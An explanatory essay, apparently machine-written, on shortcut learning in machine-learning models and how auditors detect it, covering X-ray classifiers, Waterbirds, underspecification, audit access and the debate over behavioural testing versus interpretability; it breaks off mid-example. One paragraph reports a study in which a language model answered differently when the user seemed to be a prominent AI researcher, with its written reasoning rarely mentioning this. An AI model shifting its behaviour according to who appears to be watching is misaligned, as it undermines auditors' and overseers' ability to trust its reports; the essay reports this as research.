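# Can Hidden Shortcuts in Black-Box Models Be Made Visible to Auditors?

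## What black-box models, shortcuts and audits are

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers feed it thousands or millions of inputs together with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match those answers. The result often works very well, but its developers may not know which features of the input the outputs depend on. A program meant to recognise cows may respond to grass, because most of the photographs in its training data showed cows in fields. Researchers call a rule like that a shortcut. An auditor is a person, an organisation or an AI agent that examines a model on behalf of others, usually without having built it. Auditors want to find shortcuts before they cause harm, but the structure of modern models makes this hard.

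### A function with millions of parameters

A trained model is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of an X-ray, and the output a probability that the patient has pneumonia. The parameters θ, also called weights, are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model computes. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

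A very small neural network shows what the parameters do:

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + …

Each term is one "neuron". It takes a weighted sum of the input values, replaces a negative result with zero, and contributes the result to the output. The w's, b's and v's are parameters and stay the same for every input. The values of the max(…) expressions are activations, intermediate numbers that the network computes anew for each X-ray. Real networks stack many such layers. An image classifier may have several million parameters, and a large language model may have tens of billions or more.

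Someone who has all of a model's parameters can compute its exact output for any input but still cannot say what rule it follows, partly because no single parameter represents a rule. For example, if a network's score rises whenever a metal tag appears in the corner of an image, that effect comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights also help process the rest of the image.

Many different parameter settings also compute the same function. Swapping the first neuron in the formula with the second, along with all their weights, does not change the sum. A layer of 100 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁷ such orderings. Doubling w₁ and b₁ and halving v₁ changes every weight in that neuron but leaves the output identical. So the value of one weight means nothing by itself. Training runs that start from different random numbers also tend to produce models with quite different parameters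 but nearly the same outputs on ordinary inputs, though their outputs may differ on unusual ones.

A model is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Publishing all of its weights does not change this, so a model can be a black box without being secret.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut and illustrates it with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network learned to go by position.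 It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a nested set of decision rules. Only some possible rules give the right answers on the training data. Only some of those also pass a held-out test, which uses examples that the developers set aside from the same source. A rule that works on the training data but fails the held-out test has overfitted, meaning that it depends on accidents of the particular training examples. Only some of the rules that pass keep working under a distribution shift, when the data in use differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails under the shift, because it relies on a feature other than the intended one and the two no longer reliably occur together.

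Nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the intended feature and position as an unintended one. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". An auditor therefore needs a statement of what the model should use, but nobody can write a complete one for a complicated task.

A shortcut differs from an ordinary error, such as misjudging a faint shadow while relying on the right features. A classifier with a shortcut is right most of the time and fails on just those inputs where the substitute feature doesn't match the true answer. This pattern also distinguishes shortcuts from noise, since blurred images and mislabelled examples push the outputs in no consistent direction.

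Unfair treatment and shortcuts overlap only in part. Amazon built a hiring tool from records of past decisions, and the tool favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because other details, such as the name of an all-women college, also indicated gender. Geirhos and colleagues count this as a shortcut but add that only some fairness problems arise this way. A model that identifies cows by the grass around them uses a shortcut but treats nobody unfairly. A model can also seem unfair without using a shortcut. For example, a lender's model might turn down people from a poor district because of a repayment pattern that holds wherever anyone checks it. Many people would call that unfair, even though the pattern reliably predicts repayment.

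An older name for the phenomenon is the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans got the right answers by responding to his trainer's involuntary movements rather than by doing arithmetic. The trainer did not know he was giving cues.

### An X-ray classifier and a chatbot

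The standard example of a shortcut comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in some of the collections than in others. It was the label on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Any feature of an image that identifies the hospital is therefore a strong clue to the label, even if it has nothing to do with the lungs. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two sources. It relied partly on the small markers that staff place in the picture to show left and right, though many other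 regions of the image also contributed.

As a simplified example, suppose that one of two hospitals treats much sicker patients and puts a metal tag in the corner of every X-ray. A classifier trained on images from both gives a higher pneumonia score when the tag is present. It does well on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but misses sick patients at a third hospital that uses no tag. The tag is a shortcut that substitutes for the intended feature, the state of the lungs. In real medical cases, the shortcut is rarely a single object that an auditor could point to.

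Something similar happens in language models when the answer to a question changes with a detail about the person asking. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots from a dataset that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before a new question, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor, and compared how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". A physician had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gave detectably different answers to Black and White users on a little under half of these questions.

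That figure comes from medical questions the team chose because the model was least certain about them, and a small influence is easiest to detect on such questions. A detectable shift in the odds of a "yes" also does not necessarily reverse the answer. Whole conversations differ in subject as well as style, so it remains unclear which feature caused the shift.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran a tighter comparison in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). They kept the task fixed and changed only the user identity given with it, such as a name, an e-mail address and a short professional background. When the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reported less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would. The drop was 1.4 percentage points on average, and 5.0 points for one researcher whose identity produced one of the largest effects.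 These shifts are small and hard to notice, since the written reasoning in the main runs mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials.

The word "shortcut" fits these cases loosely, because neither team showed that the detail about the user had accompanied right answers in the training data. The auditor still faces the same problem, because an output depends on something it should not. A model's internal processing may also differ from what its outputs suggest. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, a 2026 paper, describes a test with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true answers from false ones. Cues about the user's identity changed which answer Llama 3.3 expressed, while the network's internal information about which answers were true stayed comparable.

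### Who audits, and what they may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. What an auditor can do depends on the access that the developer or the law grants. The paper distinguishes four main kinds of access, which the X-ray classifier can illustrate.

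| Access | What the auditor gets | With the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to choose inputs and see the outputs | Submit the same X-ray with and without the tag |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as probabilities or certain activations | See the exact probability behind a "yes" or "no" |
| White-box | All parameters and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Trace which activations change when the tag appears |
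| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Discover that the two hospitals had very different pneumonia rates |

Developers worry that their models' parameters will leak if auditors get white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum for an informative audit.

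Auditors range from university researchers to regulators, and their rights of access vary widely. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for source code, weights, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use. Certifiers of high-risk AI systems, which EU law calls notified bodies, have weaker rights. In the 2024 wording of the European Commission's *Annex 7*, they get the parameters only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

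In the United States the arrangements are mostly voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI had already signed up four outside groups in November. According to the company's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including saved versions of models, source code and training data, and one of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. The terms are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. There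 is still no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves, Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### What an auditor may be asking

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to know different things. A patient may want to know why the classifier gave this X-ray a high score. A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier would rather know what general rule it follows. A safety inspector who has heard about the tag may only want to know whether the tag affects the scores at all.

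An explanation that answers the patient's question may not help the inspector. Suppose an X-ray has no tag and shows an obviously diseased lung. "The score is high because of the lung" correctly explains that score, but the same classifier may still respond to the tag in every image that contains one. The inspector can test for this by pasting a tag onto a hundred X-rays and checking whether the scores rise. This test shows whether the tag matters but not what else is in the rule, and the inspector can run it only if someone has already thought of the tag. A full account of the general rule would serve all three people, but it is by far the hardest of these to obtain.

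European law has so far dealt mainly with questions like the patient's. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made that lets them understand and challenge it (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over a complex mathematical formula does not meet that duty (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*), and a list of several million weights presumably would not either.

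### Four views on what to do

Researchers disagree about how auditors should look for shortcuts. Some think auditors should test a model's behaviour on well-chosen inputs without examining its internals. Others would replace black-box models, at least where the stakes are high, with models simple enough for a person to read. Those who favour feature attribution keep the black box and score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of the network carry out which steps of its computation.

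## Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

All four views are responses to a weakness in how developers normally check a model. The usual held-out test catches overfitting but not shortcuts.

### Two rules and one test set

Take any two rules, g and h. A rule's test score is the fraction of test examples on which its answer matches the recorded label. Wherever g and h give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their scores can differ only because of examples on which they disagree:

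|score(g) − score(h)| ≤ share of test examples where g(x) ≠ h(x)

If a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on the whole test set, they get the same score, even if they would give different answers elsewhere. Collecting more examples from the same source helps only if that source contains cases where the two disagree. Such cases are scarce because the feature the shortcut relies on usually accompanies the right answer in that source.

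In the example of the two hospitals and the metal tag, suppose the test set has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of the images. The real sign of disease in the lung matches in only 85%, since some sick lungs look clear and some healthy ones look cloudy. One model bases its diagnosis on the tag and another on the lung.

| Where the test images come from | Model that reads the tag | Model that reads the lung |
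|---|---|---|
| The same two hospitals | 95% | 85% |
| A hospital where tags appear at random | 50% | 85% |

A developer who chooses by held-out score will choose the model that reads the tag. Letting a model use both features would not help, because the most accurate rule for these two hospitals is to follow the tag every time. If the tag and the lung sign err independently, they disagree in 18.5% of the images, and the tag is right in 77% of those.

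The shortcut is harder to notice when the tag matches the diagnosis more closely. If the tag matches in 99.9% of images and the second model reads the lung perfectly, a test set of 2,000 images will contain about two on which the models give different answers, so they will score about 99.9% and 100%. About one in seven such test sets will contain no such images (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). If 1% of the labels are wrong, as can easily happen, 20 mislabelled images will also obscure the two informative ones. The tag reader's accuracy will still drop to 50% on images where the tags are random.

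### Why training tends to find the shortcut

The arithmetic shows that a shortcut can pass the test, but not that training will produce one. When the tag matches the diagnosis more often than the lung does, training favors a model that reads the tag because it makes fewer errors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and give an example from dermatology. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate rule on that data had to use the ink.

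Networks can also rely on a feature that is no better than the alternatives, or even worse. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules under standard training. They call a feature simple if one threshold separates the two classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands, so that separating them takes several thresholds.

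In one of their experiments, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle underneath. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. The team trained four standard image networks on these pictures, then shuffled one half among the test images so that it no longer indicated the answer. Shuffling the vehicles didn't affect the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. The networks had ignored the vehicles, even though one of the four designs, when trained on vehicles alone, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

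Another experiment used artificial data in which a simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time and each of several complex features gave it every time. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data but fell to 50% when the team scrambled the simple feature, so they were using only the less accurate feature. When the team removed the simple feature before training, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. This showed that neither network size nor a shortage of data had prevented them from learning the complex features before.

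Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a one-layer network like the small formula given earlier. Training puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature and leaves the weights for an equally informative complex feature close to their random starting values. This is probably partly because training changes parameters only while errors remain, and few remain once the network can classify most examples correctly using the simple feature.

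It is less certain how far this carries over to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real shortcuts are usually the simple features. A metal tag is a simple feature, but faint traces of a scanner's image processing may not be.

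Models with nearly the same test score can also differ by chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The copies' ordinary test scores were almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran a stress test, which uses inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

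The same thing happened with a model intended for clinics. The team made ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values of the last training stage. The copies' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The probabilities from two copies were equally trustworthy for all four familiar camera types but differed clearly in trustworthiness for the new type. Copies of the language model BERT that resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

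Any accurate model trained on the ink data would use the ink, so an auditor who finds the problem once has found it for every copy. With underspecification, as in these results, retraining with a new seed can add or remove a shortcut without changing the held-out score, so an audit of last month's copy may not hold for this month's. But a model that uses the right features may then be available without any loss of accuracy, if the developers can recognise it.

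### Documented cases

The X-ray study described earlier shows how much a shortcut can add to a test score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured performance by AUC in the journal version of that study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

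A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. Ranking images only by the hospital they came from gave 0.861 on the combined test set. The network also scored much lower within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

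Zech and colleagues then checked whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, held-out images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
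| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the held-out test and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is statistically clear in all four unbalanced cases and absent in the balanced one.

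Using data from a single hospital may not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network classified all 6,254 test images correctly as inpatient or emergency department scans, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned why the scans were distinguishable only afterwards, by inspecting images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set of scans with inverted colours.

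Testing at an outside hospital is the obvious next step, and it catches many shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors using positive X-rays from one place and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and their negatives came from more than 112,000 NIH images. The detectors did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

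Maps of influential pixels highlighted the left and right markers, among other things, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold. Only a handful of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Simpler models had the same trouble with outside data. So did models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, even though the positives and negatives in the Spanish collection came from the same region.

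But a shortcut can also survive a test on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on position in one would keep some of its inflated score when tested on the other. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. The tube is easier to spot on an X-ray than the collapse, so a network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

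Auditors can look for shortcuts in the data before a model exists. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small detectors that each respond to one property, such as image sharpness. If such a detector can separate positive from negative cases, the data contains that shortcut. The method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can find only shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

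Most of these cases also involved a real disease to detect, so it is hard to say how much of a score came from the shortcut. Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health avoided this problem in 2024 by choosing a task that should be impossible. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at more than 25,000, and Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. When the team removed differences such as the scanner's manufacturer or the clinic, the networks picked up other patterns. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Zech's network scored 0.733 on the NIH images for a disease that does show on X-rays, so an AUC of that size is weak evidence that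 a model has found anything medical. Hill and colleagues add that a network's ability to detect something like the year does not prove that it uses the year in another task.

Text datasets have similar problems. Developers long tested language models on pairs of sentences, asking whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models could answer many questions in popular datasets of this kind when shown only one of the two sentences. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions had often used words like "never" and "nothing", and the held-out questions contained the same pattern.

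### Scoring each group separately

If an average hides the failures, an auditor can split the test set and score each part. The standard demonstration is a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Type of bird and type of background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

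worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on group g)

A standard network got 97.3% of the test images right on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so rare groups barely affect it. If a group makes up 1.2% of the images, a fall in its accuracy from 100% to 60% lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. The gap was larger when the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. Accuracy there was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

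Splitting the training data in the same way would not have revealed the shortcut, because the network classified the Waterbirds training images correctly in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had enough parameters to fit these exceptions individually while still relying on the background in general. Auditors therefore need new examples from the rare groups to expose the shortcut.

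This check also requires the auditor to suspect the right feature. In the tag example, an auditor who suspects the tag can pick out the roughly 100 images in 2,000 where tag and diagnosis differ. The model that relies on the tag gets all of them wrong, while the model that relies on the lungs gets about 85 right, so the auditor can tell which one uses the shortcut. An auditor who suspects the patient's age instead will divide the same 2,000 images differently and may find good accuracy in all four groups, even for the model that relies on the tag.

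An auditor's suspicion about the shortcut does not have to be exactly right. In a further experiment with the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues used group labels to train a network to do well on its worst group rather than on average. When the groups were based on gender, the correct attribute, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training under the same settings. When they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, it still reached 78.9%. But an auditor cannot split the data by every feature, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Ten features and a two-way diagnosis give 2,048 groups, more than there are images in the test set.

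Waterbirds is also easier to audit than most real data. Because Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures, they could put equal numbers of each bird on land and water in the test set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting shortcuts when data is scarce and false correlations are very strong. They note that developers often choose between models using data with the same false correlation as the training data, and rarely have labels showing which group each example belongs to. In their experiments, there were too few examples that broke the correlation to choose between models reliably.

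### Larger models and newer tests

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by today's standards, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that scale has not solved the problem, at least for models that handle images. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models that connect pictures with text, from 16 model families. In comparisons where only model size differed, larger models gained 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy on average. A developer who checked only that score would have missed a 4.2% fall in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a dataset in which each type of car usually appears with a particular background and a particular nearby object.

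Waterbirds and UrbanCars are artificial, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from mistakes on realistic questions about images. It collected errors by OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept those that could be traced to a misleading feature, which left 124 types of false correlation. Each type was tested with the original image and ten synthetic ones. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the failures carried over to other models. This score does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen after a strong model had failed on them, and newer models may do better. Further training on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on types of correlation that the training had not covered, so developers may be able to reduce shortcuts that nobody has named individually.

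Current medical models show related weaknesses. *RoentMod*, a 2026 tool that edits X-rays, added signs of a single disease to disease-free images, and existing models often raised their predictions for other diseases too. Some of this may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia, but it would also happen if the models relied on which diseases tend to occur together. Developers increasingly build several medical tools on one large pre-trained model, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, another 2026 project, warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to all of them.

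Few developers seem to check for shortcuts. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of papers published between 2010 and 2024, found that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for them nor report on them.

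## The view that behaviour should be tested and the internals left alone

Zech's team exposed its pneumonia network's shortcut with X-rays from a hospital system in Indiana, and Sagawa's team exposed the one in Waterbirds with pictures of birds against unusual backgrounds. Neither team had to work out what any weight in its network did. Some philosophers and AI researchers think auditors should usually work this way. If a held-out test misses a shortcut, they would design a better test, and they consider explaining the network's internals optional at most.

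### The shared argument

The case for this view comes from several fields, and few of its authors would accept every step. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People want to understand a model because they want something else, such as accurate, safe or fair decisions.
2. Whether they get it depends on the model's outputs for the inputs it will meet in use.
3. Good tests can provide strong evidence about those outputs even if nobody knows how the model produces them.
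4. For a large network, an account of the internals that a person could follow is either out of reach or no more trustworthy than the tests.
5. Insisting on such an account is costly, because it rules out more accurate models or takes effort away from testing.

Auditors should therefore test behaviour, and regulators should approve a model only for the uses that the tests cover.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is usually a means to a further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. A hospital that worries about unequal treatment can compare a classifier's error rates across groups of patients without interpreting the network. Krishnan also finds the term too vague to be very useful, but doesn't claim to have made a "decisive case" for abandoning the concept. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*,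 lists three things people might want to understand: the prediction, the inner workings, or the justification for the prediction. Explaining how a signal travelled through a network does not justify the output, just as describing someone's firing neurons does not justify their answer to a question.

An auditor looking for shortcuts wants to know whether the tag raises the score. This is a limited causal question about inputs and outputs, so an experiment on the inputs can answer it.

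Medicine is a familiar example of people relying on something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also sometimes badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Researchers also hoped that high doses of vitamins would prevent disease, but they stopped one large trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not.

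Some authors conclude that preferring a simpler but less accurate medical model is a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If doctors ignore a black box's advice, its extra accuracy doesn't help patients.

The comparison with drugs supports relying on tests only if the tests are demanding. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so a large difference in outcomes almost certainly comes from the drug. A held-out test has no such intervention, so a high score doesn't show whether the model used the tag or the disease. A classifier that relies on tags also performs differently from one hospital to another, whereas aspirin works much the same way in all of them. People who draw the comparison generally accept this, and want developers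 to validate models on data from many settings, run trials against ordinary care, and keep checking accuracy as clinics change.

### When a process counts as reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when doctors may believe a model's output. They call it computational reliabilism. On this theory, doctors may believe the output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no human could follow the process. Their definition amounts to:

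P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the process is unreliable and earlier results were right by luck)

They list four signs of reliability. Developers can compare a system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether the results reflect the model's core features or are artefacts of a poor simplification. Similar systems may have a record of success or failure. Experts in the field can judge the system and its results.

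The inequality favours a reliable process over a lucky one, but it can't be used to tell which of them produced a given run of correct answers. A classifier that reads the metal tag is reliable only where the tag and the disease occur together. So any claim of reliability must state the range of inputs it covers, and an auditor must check that the model is used only within that range.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations don't solve the problem. Suppose a second program produces a heat map that is meant to show how the classifier reached its diagnosis. The doctor has reason to believe the map only if someone has shown that the second program works correctly, and that program may be opaque too. This is a serious objection to explanations added to a black box, but a weaker one to models simple enough to read directly. Developers could also test the explaining program, as Durán and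 Jongsma would have them test the classifier.

Their position is not purely behavioural. They say that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later list transparency among the signs of reliability and call it necessary but not sufficient. They also deny that a trustworthy output settles what a doctor should do. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

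### The comparison with human decisions

Hospitals, banks and courts already rely on human decision-makers whose thinking nobody can inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of black boxes therefore apply a double standard. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression of the applicant's grooming and then give a respectable reason. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects both judges and jurors, even though they try hard to be impartial. When a judge lists the factors behind a sentence, nobody can see how the judge's brain set their relative weights.

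Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that behaviour can be explained at different levels. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a good explanation is that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A list of her brain states would be longer and much less useful. They think explanations of automated decisions should likewise say which factors counted and how much, without describing how the system works internally. In a 2018 report, a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that human officials could not meet that standard either.

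Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the reasoning that because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This inference is weak because two equally opaque decision-makers may both need closer scrutiny. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Zerilli and colleagues themselves allow a higher standard if AI becomes considerably more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Otherwise they want the standard to depend on the stakes. For medical screening or parole, they recommend certification in advance and regular checks of results, whether a person or a machine decides.

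One reason people ask more of machines may be that they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think, in research described by Young (2022). But people do have some real familiarity with human error. A hospital needs to check whether a network diagnoses pneumonia from a metal tag, but it doesn't need to check its radiologists for this. A network is much easier to test, though, because an auditor can show it the same X-ray a thousand times with small changes, and it will not get tired or remember the earlier versions.

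### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, doubt that anyone will be able to explain large models part by part. They compare such models to the weather and the brain, where countless weak interactions produce the overall behaviour. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracing molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary that short will also leave out rare cases, where failures often occur.

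This is a good argument against expecting a complete account, but an auditor looking for a shortcut needs much less. A short statement such as "The score rises when there is a tag in the corner" can be true and useful even if the rest of the network can't be summarised. Hendrycks and Hiscott also don't want auditors to rely on behaviour alone. They share the testers' doubts about tracing individual parts, but they favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which they compare to the way other sciences start from large-scale properties.

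### Changing one feature at a time

Auditors who examine a model's behaviour have better tools than the held-out test. A stress test, such as the one using pixelated photographs in the study by D'Amour and colleagues, shows whether a model fails under particular conditions, but it may not show why. To find out whether a specific feature matters, an auditor can compare the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in that feature.

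Suppose the tag-reading classifier adds up a total s from the tag, the cloudiness of the lung and any other signs of disease, and converts it into a probability of pneumonia p:

s = −2 + 3·(tag present) + 1·(lung looks cloudy) + (points for other signs of disease)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

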